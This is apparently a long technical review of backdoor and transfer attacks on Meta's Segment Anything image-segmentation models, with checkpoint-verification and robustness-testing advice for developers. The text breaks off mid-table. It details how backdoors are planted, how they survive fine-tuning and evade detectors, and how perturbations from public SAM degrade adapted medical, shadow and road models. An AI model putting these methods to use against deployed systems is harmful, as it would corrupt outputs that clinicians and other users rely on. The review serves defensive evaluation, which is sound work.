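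BadVSFM trains the encoder and the mask decoder separately. The encoder learns to map every frame containing the trigger to the features of another picture, chosen by the attacker, while keeping its normal features for clean frames. The decoder then learns to return an empty mask for those features, whatever the prompt. The training took 167 minutes on a server with eight GPUs, compared with 98 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

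The table shows results on DAVIS, a set of short videos, when 5% of the training data contained the coloured patch. J&F is the average of IoU and a score for the accuracy of the mask's outline. The last column shows how often the mask was empty on frames with the trigger.

| Prompt | IoU on clean video, untampered → backdoored | J&F on clean video, untampered → backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
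| Point | 0.642 → 0.556 | 0.526 → 0.377 | 93.0% |
| Box | 0.902 → 0.852 | 0.729 → 0.586 | 92.2% |
| Mask | 0.909 → 0.895 | 0.740 → 0.643 | 48.3% |

Mask prompts were the most resistant because they specify exactly where the object is in the first frame. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe performance on clean video as largely preserved, but they mostly compare BadVSFM with other backdoored models. J&F is lower than for the untampered model by enough that a careful user could notice. The losses were mostly smaller on LVOS, a set of longer videos, where IoU with point prompts fell from 0.610 to 0.575. A user would also need the original model for comparison, and might attribute a lower score to the new data.

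The trigger doesn't have to look artificial. When the researchers used a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball instead of the patch, the attack succeeded on 91% to 94% of frames with point prompts. They added these objects digitally, so the experiment doesn't show how well real ones would work. The patch still worked after heavy JPEG compression, but covering three quarters of it reduced the success rate to 68%.

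The second study, *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker who can alter some of the training images and masks but has no control over the training itself. Its attack, BadSeg, uses a substitute model to choose the trigger's shape, size, position, number and opacity. The study tested BadSeg on the smallest SAM 2 with LabPics, a set of 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments. The attack's success rate was 91.3% for distorting masks, 90.8% for erasing them, and 91.7% for creating masks where there was no object.

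The study reports that SAM remained useful on clean images, but it gives no scores for this and includes no tests of defences on SAM. The effect on clean images varied among other segmentation networks. ConvNeXt-T's average IoU fell by less than 0.01 in the four main attacks, while PSPNet's fell from 0.589 to as low as 0.491.

The main ConvNeXt-T results also match those from a run in which the attacker altered 20% of the training images, which is a lot for an outsider. When the attacker altered 5%, most of the attacks still succeeded between 85% and 90% of the time.

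The two studies seem to disagree about whether altering training data is enough to plant a backdoor in SAM 2. Standard data poisoning hardly worked in BadVSFM's experiments, but BadSeg reached a success score of 91%. BadSeg used a more carefully chosen trigger, and the studies used different sizes of SAM 2 and different images. They may also have measured success differently. BadVSFM counts a frame only if the whole mask is empty, while BadSeg's usual score is the share of targeted pixels that change. Neither study tested the other's attack, so it is unclear which difference matters most. Until that is known, developers should assume that poisoned data alone could be enough.

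### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a developer's own clean images may not remove a backdoor. Those images don't contain the trigger, so the training doesn't correct the model's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

In the BadVSFM study, fine-tuning on clean video barely weakened the backdoor. The researchers fine-tuned the backdoored SAM 2 for ten rounds, using 1%, 5% or 10% as much data as the original training set. With 10%, the attack succeeded on 97.8% of frames for point prompts and 98.4% for box prompts, both higher than before fine-tuning. For mask prompts, the success rate fell only from 48.3% to 44.1%.

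Fine-tuning can also hide signs of tampering. It raised the backdoored model's IoU for point prompts on clean video from 0.556 to 0.784, above the untampered model's 0.642. A developer looking only at that score would think the model had improved. But its J&F was still below the untampered model's, so checking more than one score would help.

BadSeg's backdoors were less durable in the networks the researchers used to test defences. Fine-tuning on 1% clean data made little difference, but 10% cut the backdoors' success rates from 91–98% to 49–58%. A trigger that still works about half the time would be unacceptable in a hospital.

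Neither experiment involved training a new decoder, which developers usually do when they adapt SAM. Another BadVSFM result suggests that training one might not stop the attack. With point prompts, the attack succeeded on 94.4% of frames when the researchers tampered only with SAM 2's encoder, and on 3.9% when they tampered only with the decoder. The backdoor therefore depends mainly on the encoder, which most developers keep.

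Adapters and LoRA leave the encoder's original weights in place, so they would probably preserve more of a backdoor than full fine-tuning. The new decoder might not return an empty mask, but it would still receive the features of the attacker's picture instead of the real one. Neither study tested this.

### Detection tests on SAM

The BadVSFM researchers tried two detection methods on SAM 2. STRIP alters an input in several ways and flags it if the model's output hardly changes, since a trigger can force the same output each time. Spectral Signatures looks for unusual patterns in the features of training samples. Neither method detected the attack reliably, and the attack still succeeded on 97.9% of frames with point prompts after each one.

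Two methods for repairing the model also failed. With point prompts, the attack still succeeded between 91.5% and 98.2% of the time after pruning, which removes parts of a network, and 91.5% of the time after PGBD, which adjusts the network's internal features.

Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested detection methods on other segmentation networks, with similarly poor results. STRIP separated clean images from triggered ones at a rate close to chance. The best result came from Beatrix, which looks for unusual relationships among a network's features. It found 55% of the triggered images in an attack that relabelled pavement as road, but far fewer in the other attacks.

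Researchers designed most of these detectors for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A segmentation backdoor may change only a small part of the output, so the overall statistics look normal. A clean result from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence that a SAM checkpoint is safe.

### Who could plant a backdoor

Planting a backdoor in Meta's original release would be difficult. An outsider would have to break into Meta's systems or publishing account, or poison its training data. The lowest poisoning rate in the BadVSFM tests was 2%, which for the original SAM would mean about 220,000 of its 11 million images. The attacker would also have to corrupt the matching masks, which Meta produced itself. For SAM 3, Carion and colleagues used an automated system to annotate more than four million concepts. An attack on that system could affect every later user, but neither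 backdoor study attempted one.

Tampering with a re-upload is much easier. An attacker needs an account on a model-sharing site, a few hours on a GPU server and a believable name for the file. But the attacker presents the re-upload as identical to Meta's model, so anyone with the original can expose the tampering by comparing the weights.

An adapted checkpoint is just as easy to tamper with and harder to check, because its weights are supposed to differ from Meta's. If the publisher used full fine-tuning or merged LoRA into the model, comparing the weights with Meta's can't separate useful changes from harmful ones. If the publisher used adapters or supplied LoRA separately, the encoder's original weights should still match Meta's exactly. A match rules out tampering in the largest part of the model, but the added parts could still contain a backdoor.

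BadVSFM also tests its attack on modified models, including MedSAM2 and BioSAM2, which other groups built from SAM 2 for medical images. With mask prompts, the attack succeeded on up to 88.6% of frames for BioSAM2, compared with at most 66.1% for SAM 2. These tests used ordinary videos, so they don't show how the attack would perform on medical scans.

Small training sets make data poisoning more practical too. An attacker could alter 5% of LabPics by changing only about 110 photographs. A developer who downloads a clean SAM can still end up with a backdoored model if they fine-tune it on images and masks from people they don't know.

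The safest approach is to start from Meta's checkpoint and fine-tune it on data with a known origin. If a developer has to use someone else's adapted model, they can ask for the training data and settings and try to reproduce the model from Meta's weights. Developers should do the checks below in order and complete the first four before anyone loads the file.

| Check | What it can't detect |
|---|---|
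| 1. Download from Meta's page if possible. Otherwise, trace the copy back to Meta, and record the account and the exact version. | A compromised publisher, or poisoned data in the original training set |
| 2. Compare the file's SHA-256 hash with that of Meta's file, obtained separately from the copy. | Any fault in Meta's own file. The check doesn't work on converted or adapted models. |
| 3. Choose safetensors over .pt or .pth, and read any scripts before running them. | A backdoor in the weights |
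| 4. Scan any pickle file. | Instructions that the scanner misreads or doesn't recognise, and all backdoors |
| 5. Load a pickle file only in restricted mode, with PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, on an isolated machine. | Loading flaws that nobody has found yet, and all backdoors |
| 6. Compare the weights with Meta's, one matrix at a time. | Tampering among the changes that fine-tuning would make anyway, or in added adapters and decoders |
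| 7. Run the model and Meta's original on the same clean images, and compare several scores. | A backdoor that does little harm to clean images, or one whose side effects fine-tuning has repaired |
| 8. Try a backdoor detector, and treat any warning as a reason to reject the model. | Most of the backdoors in the two studies |

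## Testing an adapted model with perturbations computed on public SAM

A checkpoint can pass every check in that table and still be easy to fool, because perturbations also work on models that nobody has tampered with. A developer can measure this weakness the way an attacker would exploit it, by computing perturbations on public SAM and running the adapted model on the altered images. Xia and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, UMI-GRAT ("universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack"), and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It cut the Dice score of a model that outlines organs in CT scans from 81.88 to 5.22 without using the model's weights, task or training data.

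### The attacker's problem

Xia and colleagues assume that the attacker has the public model f and an image x, but not the adapted model g. The attacker wants the perturbation that does the most damage to g:

maximise L(g(x), g(x + δ)), where the attacker computes δ from f and x alone, and no value in δ exceeds ε in size

The attacker can't calculate this loss because it depends on the private weights of g. It also depends on the task, since a shadow detector and an organ segmentation model fail in different ways. UMI-GRAT therefore attacks the image encoder's features instead of the mask, and uses the public encoder to measure how far they move.

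Either substitution can fail. The new decoder may not use the features that changed the most, in which case the mask hardly changes. Or the perturbation may change the public encoder's features a lot but the fine-tuned encoder's only a little. UMI-GRAT is mainly meant to solve the second problem.

### Why the public gradient points the wrong way

SAM's image encoder is a chain of layers, 12 in ViT-B and 32 in ViT-H. For each layer, a matrix J describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Multiplying these matrices together gives the gradient at the pixels. For an encoder with only two layers, the two gradients would be:

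public SAM: v × J₂ × J₁

adapted model: v × (J₂ + H₂) × (J₁ + H₁)

Here v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features, and each H is the change that fine-tuning made to a layer. In a linear layer with LoRA, H is just the added matrix BA. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the attacker's error:

v × (J₂H₁ + H₂J₁ + H₂H₁)

The attacker doesn't know H₁ or H₂, so they can't correct for the error. With 12 layers, the error has 4,095 terms, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

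The formula shows where the error comes from but not how large it is, which depends on the fine-tuning. It also omits the difference between the two models' features at each layer, because Xia and colleagues evaluate both products at the adapted model's features, whereas an attacker running public SAM gets SAM's features.

A small example shows how much a wrong gradient can cost. Suppose an image has two pixels, with these gradients:

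| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on public SAM | 1 | −0.2 |
| Gradient on the adapted model | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Signed step computed on public SAM | +1 | −1 |
| Best signed step for the adapted model | +1 | +1 |

The step computed on public SAM raises the adapted model's loss by 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.5 per unit of budget. The best step raises it by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The attacker gets less than half of the possible damage, although the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. (Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.85.)

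Signed steps make the problem worse because they move pixel B as far as pixel A, and in the wrong direction, even though public SAM's gradient at B is weak. Leaving B unchanged would have gained 0.8.

### A starting perturbation learned in advance

UMI-GRAT starts each attack from a perturbation that the attacker prepared in advance. Xia and colleagues reason that some of SAM's weaknesses are general enough to survive fine-tuning, and that a perturbation effective on thousands of unrelated images probably exploits them. They computed theirs on the ViT-H encoder using 20,000 natural images, half from ImageNet and half from SAM's training set.

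The perturbation has two jobs. It should already disturb the encoder's features on most images, and it should be a good place to start, so that a few more steps on a new image do a lot of damage. For each training image, the algorithm makes two revised copies of the current perturbation. One copy comes from looking for the smallest change that pushes the feature distance past a set threshold. The other comes from five ordinary attack steps. The algorithm then moves the perturbation toward both copies:

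new δ = δ + η × ½ × [(copy 1 − δ) + (copy 2 − δ)]

With η = 1, the value the paper uses, the new perturbation is the average of the two copies. If the perturbation is 2 at some pixel and the copies have 6 and 4, the new value is 5. The procedure goes through the image set seven times, which takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it once and can reuse the result on any image and any adapted model.

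Before attacking an image, UMI-GRAT adjusts the starting perturbation with one signed step of 4/255. This step is meant to reduce the difference between the image's average features and those of natural photographs, since a CT slice looks very different from the pictures on which the perturbation was learned. The printed algorithm adds the signed gradient of this difference, which would increase it, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the step against the released code.

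### A loss that imitates fine-tuning

The other part of UMI-GRAT changes the loss that the ten attack steps try to raise. An ordinary feature attack looks only at the encoder's final output. The "gradient robust loss" also includes the outputs of earlier layers, with random weights:

loss = size of [D_m + (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w_(m−1)D_(m−1)) / (m − 1)]

D_i is the difference between the altered and clean images' features after layer i, and m is the number of layers. The weights w come from a normal distribution, so the gradient at each step is a slightly different mixture, as if the attacker were targeting a slightly different model.

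In the two-pixel example, suppose an earlier layer contributes a gradient of (0.2, 0.6), and its random weight is +1 at one step and −1 at the next. The first gradient is (1.2, 0.4), so both pixels go up. The second is (0.8, −0.8), so A goes up again and B comes back down. After two steps, A has moved by 2, B is where it started, and the adapted model's loss has risen by 1.6, or 0.8 per step, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary attack. The random weights keep the attack from consistently moving B in the wrong direction, though they provide no information about which direction is right.

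This depends on how much the earlier layer contributes. If it contributed less than 0.2 at pixel B, the gradient there would stay negative at both steps, and the attack would make the same mistake as before.

The derivation motivates this loss but doesn't prove that it is the best one. Fine-tuning changes a model in directions that suit its task, whereas the weights are random, and the derivation drops terms in which the noise from several layers multiplies together. In one direct check, Xia and colleagues computed perturbations for the same CT images on public SAM and on the medical model, and compared their directions. The gradient robust loss produced closer agreement between the two than two earlier methods did.

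### Results on three kinds of adapted model

The medical victim model was SAMed, a LoRA model from *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2023). The shadow and camouflage victim models were adapter models from *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). All three had retrained decoders.

Every attack had a perturbation budget of 10/255 and ran for ten steps. MI-FGSM, the standard attack in the comparison, takes signed steps with momentum, so each step also depends on earlier gradients. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while computing the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the exact picture. ILPD attacks the features of an intermediate layer. In the table, CT results are Dice scores out of 100, shadow results are balanced error rates in per cent, and the last three columns give the structure measure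 Sα on three sets of camouflaged objects. An attack lowers Dice and Sα and raises the error rate.

| | CT Dice | Shadow error | COD10K | CAMO | CHAMELEON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.847 | 0.896 |
| Standard attack (MI-FGSM) | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.352 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 | 0.310 | 0.327 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.329 | 0.332 |
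| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 15.56 | 0.349 | 0.321 | 0.315 |

On CT scans, UMI-GRAT left almost no overlap between the predicted and true organs. The overlap score was far below the 25.7 left by BSR, the best earlier method and so the fairest comparison. But the standard attack alone halved the score, to 40.83, so even an attacker who had never heard of UMI-GRAT could have badly degraded this model's output.

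The CT result probably comes from few patients. Xia and colleagues describe the dataset as 3,779 abdominal CT scans. *Cheap Lunch for Medical Image Segmentation by Fine-tuning SAM on Few Exemplars* (Feng, 2023) describes the same dataset as 30 scans, 18 for training and 12 for testing, so the 3,779 are almost certainly individual slices. The score without an attack, 81.88, exactly matches the one Zhang and Liu published, which suggests that the attack was tested on the same 12 scans. Because the effect is so large, twelve patients are enough to show that the attack can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would work on scans from other machines or on unusual anatomy.

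UMI-GRAT raised the shadow model's error from 1.43% to 12.46%, still well below the 50% that a blank mask would score. An error of 12.46% could mean that the model missed about a quarter of the shadow and made no other mistakes. The highest error, 33.98%, came from combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, a method that looks for perturbations that stay effective when the pixels change slightly. Adding BSR to UMI-GRAT instead made the attack weaker, reducing the error to 7.00%.

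UMI-GRAT had little room to improve on the standard attack for camouflaged objects, because the standard attack had already lowered Sα to between 0.33 and 0.37. A blank mask would score higher than that on a small object, so the attacked models were probably marking large areas of background as well as missing objects. Xia and colleagues write that UMI-GRAT performed best on COD10K and CHAMELEON, but on CHAMELEON this is true only of mean absolute error. ILPD lowered Sα slightly more there, to 0.327 compared with 0.332 for UMI-GRAT.

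Xia and colleagues think the simple attack was enough here, but not on shadows, because camouflage images are natural photographs and finding an object in one is close to what SAM already does. Encoder size and adaptation method can't explain the difference, since they are the same in both victims. The feature measurements also fit this explanation. The standard attack's perturbations lost much of their effect between public SAM and the shadow model, but almost none between public SAM and the camouflage model. A developer whose images resemble ordinary photographs should therefore expect even crude transfer attacks to work.

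### Which part of the attack matters

Xia and colleagues also tested the two parts of UMI-GRAT separately, each added to the standard attack:

| | CT Dice | Shadow error | COD10K Sα |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| With the starting perturbation only | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 |
| With the gradient robust loss only | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 |
| With both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

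On CT scans, the loss accounts for about 34 of the 36 points that UMI-GRAT gains over the standard attack. On shadows, the starting perturbation alone adds 0.4 points of error and the loss alone adds 3.8, but together they add more than 8. On camouflaged objects, the starting perturbation contributes more than the loss, though neither has much effect.

The starting perturbation takes a long time to compute offline, but the loss adds almost no time to an ordinary attack. Xia and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per image for UMI-GRAT and 0.32 for the standard attack, using 512 by 512 pixel images and one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. BSR took 2.91 seconds and PGN 3.96. At 0.36 seconds each, all 3,779 slices in the CT dataset would take about 23 minutes. A developer testing a medical model could start with the loss alone and add the starting perturbation if the model seemed to resist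 the attack.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) reproduced part of the result in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*. They ran UMI-GRAT on the shadow model and measured an error of 11.96%, close to the original 12.46%. Their own attack, VeSCA, reached 13.23%. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks on Weak Block of SAM Downstream Models*, combined a gradient robust loss with an attack on the encoder's most vulnerable layers and reported large drops in performance on medical, shadow and camouflage models.

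Xia and colleagues left open whether the same weakness exists outside image segmentation, and it has since turned up in other fields. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) describes transfer attacks from public encoders to private models that classify EEG recordings of brain activity. *TransferBreaker* (2026) deals with the equivalent problem in speech recognition, where the attacker has the public base model but not the fine-tuned one.

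### The surrogate's size and the missing noise test

The size of the surrogate affects what a developer can conclude from the CT experiment, but Xia and colleagues don't fully specify it. The medical model uses the ViT-B encoder, and they learned the starting perturbation on ViT-H. For the ten attack steps that follow, they say only that the surrogate was the open-sourced SAM. It may have been ViT-B, but the appendix doesn't confirm it. The timing test there used ViT-B, and the medical experiments ran on a smaller graphics card than the others, which would suit a smaller encoder.

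The size matters, as it did for the attack by Zheng and colleagues. In the appendix, Xia and colleagues attacked the three public SAMs on 500 images from SAM's training set, with each model outlining everything in the image without a user's prompt. The table gives the average IoU, out of 100, after UMI-GRAT, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Attack on ViT-B | Attack on ViT-L | Attack on ViT-H |
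|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| ViT-L | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
| ViT-H | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

When the surrogate was the same size as the victim, IoU was close to zero after the attack. With ViT-H as the surrogate and ViT-B as the victim, IoU was more than ten times higher. The comparison doesn't include scores for unaltered images, so we can't tell how much damage the mismatched attacks did, only that they did less than the matched ones.

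The CT result seems more likely to have come from ViT-B than from ViT-H, but a developer shouldn't rely on that. If it came from ViT-B, it describes an attacker who knows or correctly guesses the base model. If it came from ViT-H, the attack is more worrying, because it reduced Dice to 5.22 despite both a change of encoder and fine-tuning.

Xia and colleagues also did not test random noise. Some models lose accuracy when anything disturbs their input, and a medical model trained on a few clean scans might be one of them. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the fall from 81.88 to 40.83 was due to the direction of the standard attack's perturbation and how much would have happened with random noise of the same strength. Noise can't explain the further fall to 5.22 under UMI-GRAT, since both attacks had the same budget, so the missing test doesn't undermine the main finding that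 UMI-GRAT transfers better than earlier attacks. It does slightly weaken the claim that public SAM made the model vulnerable, though it would be surprising if ordinary noise did anything like this much harm.

### How to run the test

Unlike the attacker, a developer testing their own model has the adapted weights, so they can compare the transfer attack with an attack on the adapted model itself. Xia and colleagues compared only the directions of the perturbations, not the scores. The table lists a basic set of tests, with invented Dice scores for an organ model with a ViT-B encoder and a perturbation budget of 10/255.

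| Input | Invented Dice | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82 | Normal performance |
| Random noise, with each pixel value moved up or down by 10 | 79 | Sensitivity to any change of this strength |
| Standard attack computed on public ViT-B | 61 | What an attacker could do with common tools |
| UMI-GRAT computed on public ViT-B | 34 | A stronger attack by someone who knows the base model |
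| Attacks from several surrogates, keeping the worst result for each image | 27 | An attacker who can check which attack worked |
| Attack computed on the adapted model | 4 | What would happen if the private weights leaked |

Here noise lowers the score by 3 points, so the model isn't especially fragile. Beyond that, UMI-GRAT removes 45 of the 75 points that an attacker with full access could remove. Access to public SAM would therefore let an attacker do about 60% of the additional damage possible with access to the private model. If a transfer attack ever does more damage than the attack on the adapted model, the attack on the adapted model is badly set up, and the developer should fix it before trusting any of the numbers.

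The attack on the adapted model should go through the new decoder, since the developer has it. A feature attack could miss a weakness in the decoder.

**Choosing surrogates.** The surrogates should include the checkpoint from which the model was built and at least one other. Lu (2024), in supplementary material for another attack on SAM, found that perturbations overfit the encoder they were computed on, and that perturbations computed on ViT-B and ViT-L together transferred considerably better than those computed on ViT-B alone. ViT-H was left out of that combination because GPU memory was limited.

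Testers can also make new surrogates by briefly fine-tuning public SAM on unrelated images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that a method of this kind, which samples many variants of a model from one fine-tuning run, raised the attack success rate against a vision transformer image classifier from 32.2% to 53.7%. The surrogates were four older networks, not transformers. Applying the method to SAM would replace UMI-GRAT's random weights with real fine-tuning, which seems worth trying, although it would take longer.

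Testing a model built from SAM 3 requires SAM 3 as the surrogate, not the original SAM. Wang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on SAM 3 also work on SAM 3.1.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can mislead. *SW-ProxyCE* reports that in the EEG experiments, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 lowered the average balanced accuracy of fully fine-tuned models from 54.94% to 42.71%. In a few cases, however, a larger perturbation did no extra harm. The attacker maximises damage to the public encoder, and more damage there doesn't guarantee more damage to the private model. For SAM, a reasonable set of budgets would be 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 10/255, with noise tested at each.

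The tester should also check what the perturbation budget means for the type of image being altered. In the 400-unit CT window that Feng used, 10/255 is about 16 Hounsfield units. A radiologist should judge whether the altered scans would pass as normal, because noise may be easier or harder to spot in a smooth grey liver than in a street photograph.

Attack code usually works with decimal numbers, so it may produce a pixel value of 122.4, which an ordinary image file can't store. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* recommends saving altered images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPEG compression changes them, so the developer should use whichever format the real system receives. Altered CT values should be saved in the original scan format and then put through the hospital's usual conversion. The perturbation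 should be applied to the image at its original size, because SAM rescales every image before encoding it and an attacker can't skip that step.

Before running the adapted model, the developer should confirm that the perturbation greatly changes public SAM's features and masks. If it doesn't, the adapted model will pass the test because the attack was broken.

### How to report it

An average Dice score can hide serious failures. If a model outlines eight organs and an attack erases one completely, the average falls by only about an eighth. The developer should report the score for each organ or object type, the worst cases, and the share of images on which the result would have been unacceptable, using a limit set before the test. UMI-GRAT changes the result as much as possible, and a clinician would notice most of what it does to the CT model. An attacker who wanted to shrink the outline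 of a single tumour would use a targeted attack, and a developer worried about targeted attacks has to test for them separately.

The number of patients matters more than the number of images, since neighbouring slices from one scan are nearly identical. If an attack fails on all 12 patients in a test, it could still succeed on as many as 22% of patients in general, at 95% confidence. If it fails on all of 100 patients, that limit drops to about 3%. For a mapping model, the unit to count might be a town or a satellite pass.

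Repeating the attack with different random seeds is useful but doesn't replace a larger test set. Xia and colleagues ran each attack five times on a subset of their images. UMI-GRAT's CT Dice had a standard deviation of only 0.28 across these runs, but it averaged 2.01, compared with 5.22 on the full set. The standard attack averaged 31.35 on the subset, compared with 40.83 on the full set. The gap was largest for UMI-GRAT combined with PGN on shadows, where the error was 16.41% on the subset and 33.98% on the full set. A developer who reported only the spread between seeds would overstate the precision of the result.

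A good score needs to be reported carefully, because a low attack success rate may mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target rather than that the target is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies attacks between models that detect faked images and concludes that success depends on which surrogate is paired with which target. The developer in the invented example could have computed UMI-GRAT on ViT-L, seen a Dice score of 70, and wrongly concluded that the model was fairly safe.

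The same study found that keeping a model and its data secret isn't enough when the attacker can probe the model. Results from several surrogates therefore need two figures. An attacker who can't see the model's output has to choose one attack in advance, so the first figure is the result of the strongest single attack, which is 34 in the example. An attacker who can submit images and see the masks can try each attack and keep the best, which gives the second figure, 27. The first figure would normally apply to a closed hospital archive and the second to a public mapping service.

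The report should state the exact base checkpoint, the surrogates, the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the file format, the number of patients or places, and the computing time, so that someone else can repeat the test after the next round of fine-tuning. A developer whose model did well can write that "mean Dice stayed above 75 on 100 patients under UMI-GRAT from all three public SAM encoders at 8/255", but shouldn't write that the model is robust to attack.

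## How much weakness different adaptations inherit

Developers usually choose an adaptation method before they have a model to test, so it helps to know how vulnerable each method is likely to leave the model. Adapters, LoRA and an unchanged encoder all keep the public weights. In tests on encoders similar to SAM's, attacks computed on those weights remained highly effective against the adapted models. Retraining every weight had less predictable results. Some fully retrained models failed almost as badly, while others lost little accuracy, probably because training had moved their weights further from the public ones.

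There is less evidence on SAM itself. Researchers have attacked at least one SAM-based model of each kind, but with different images, tasks and scores. The widest set of results comes from VeSCA, an attack that Qin and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025.

### Searching for a region of harmful images

An ordinary attack produces one altered image, which may fool public SAM but have little effect on an adapted model. Qin and colleagues instead search for a region of images that disturb public SAM. A wider region is more likely to overlap with the images that disturb the adapted model.

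VeSCA builds the region out of simplexes, such as triangles, which have three corners, and tetrahedra, which have four. Each corner, or vertex, is an altered copy of the image under attack, and every other point in the simplex is a weighted average of the corners. If the perturbations at one pixel are +10, +4, −2 and +8 at the four corners, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is +5.6. An average always lies between the smallest and largest values, so if the corners stay within the perturbation budget, every image in the simplex does too.

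The attack finds the first corner with ten steps of the standard momentum attack, using a loss with two parts:

loss = (distance from the clean image's features) − (distance from the average features of SAM's training images)

The first part of the attack disturbs the features. The second steers the altered image towards the kind of image Meta trained SAM on, because Qin and colleagues argue that the gradients of the public and adapted encoders differ more on unfamiliar images. They estimate the average features from only 40 images, drawn at random from SAM's training set, whereas UMI-GRAT used 20,000 images to create its starting perturbation.

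Each further corner starts at the average of the existing ones, and ten more steps move it to a better position. From the third corner on, the attack maximises:

(average feature distance at random points in the simplex) + λ × log(volume of the simplex)

The second term rewards volume, which pushes the corners apart. Without it, they could all converge on the same strong image, and the simplex would shrink to a point. The first term keeps the space between the corners harmful. The weight λ decreases as the volume grows, so that volume doesn't outweigh harm.

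VeSCA builds four simplexes with four corners each. It starts the second, third and fourth simplexes in different places by cutting the first altered image into patches, rotating them and rearranging them. As printed in the paper, this step would change the image far more than the perturbation budget allows, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the released code. The final image sent to the adapted model is a randomly weighted average of corners.

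Two experiments support the attack's design. In the first, Qin and colleagues compared the centre of the region with five random points in it. The results mostly differed by less than 10%, so the attack seems to find a broad harmful region rather than a few isolated images. In the second, they removed parts of the attack and tested it on the shadow detector. The best version without the 40 training images raised the error to 6.3%. Adding the images raised the error to 11.5%, and adding the patch step raised it to 13.2%. They also tried between 20 and 200 training images, and the results levelled off at about 40.

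### What VeSCA achieved

Every attack in the table used a perturbation budget of 10/255. Road recall is the share of the true road network that the model recovers. Attacks lower every score except the shadow error.

| Adapted model and score | No attack | Standard attack | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows, balanced error rate (%) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Camouflage, Sα on CAMO | 0.847 | 0.372 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
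| Camouflage, Sα on CHAMELEON | 0.896 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Roads, recall (%) | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Grounded SAM, average precision (%) | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

The paper's main result is that VeSCA improves on earlier attacks by up to 12.7%. This is a relative figure from the road model, where recall was 22.96 under UMI-GRAT and 20.05 under VeSCA, a difference of 2.9 points, or 12.7% of 22.96. UMI-GRAT removed 66% of the model's recall on clean images, and VeSCA removed 70%. The difference matters little to someone deciding whether to use the road model.

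VeSCA is also weaker than another known attack on the shadow detector. Xia and colleagues reached an error of 33.98% by combining UMI-GRAT with PGN, a combination that Qin and colleagues left out of their comparison. VeSCA takes more than twice as long per image as UMI-GRAT, but the attacker doesn't first have to spend a long time preparing a starting perturbation.

The standard attack may worry developers more because it requires no special knowledge of SAM and halved the road model's recall.

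Attacks through SAM's own mask decoder worked much less well. Of the attacks Qin and colleagues tested, *Attack-SAM* was the weakest on every victim model. It lowered road recall only to 47.1, which isn't surprising because the road model has new decoders. But it also lowered Grounded SAM's average precision only to 46.4, even though Grounded SAM still uses SAM's decoder. The perturbation may have fitted the prompts used to compute it rather than the boxes that Grounded SAM's detector supplies.

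### The fully retrained model

Qin and colleagues write that the models they attacked include an original encoder, adapter-tuned encoders and a fully fine-tuned one, but they don't say which is which. The fully fine-tuned one is the road model, SAM-Road. Hetang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction*, started from the ViT-B encoder and trained all of its roughly 80 million weights on satellite images.

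The road-mapping model also has two new decoders. One marks pixels that are likely to be roads or intersections, which software thins into a set of points. The other determines which points to connect, using the encoder's features at each point. Corrupted features can therefore hide a road or leave its pieces unconnected.

This result shows that retraining every weight doesn't by itself remove the inherited weakness. But Hetang and colleagues trained the encoder at a tenth of the base learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so the finished encoder may have stayed close to public SAM. A model trained at a higher rate might have resisted attacks better.

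The test set was also small, with 29 large images from a collection covering 20 US cities. Qin and colleagues report only recall, which falls when the model misses real roads but doesn't change when it marks roads that don't exist. The attack may have caused either error or both.

### What the SAM results can and can't compare

The table sorts the SAM results by adaptation method and by how far the images and task are from what SAM learned. The CT result comes from UMI-GRAT and the others from VeSCA.

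| | Photographs, finding objects | Photographs, finding shadows | Satellite images | CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder unchanged | Grounded SAM: precision 51.3 → 28.9 | No test | No test | No test |
| Adapters (ViT-H) | Camouflage: Sα 0.847 → 0.316 | Error 1.0 → 13.2 | No test | No test |
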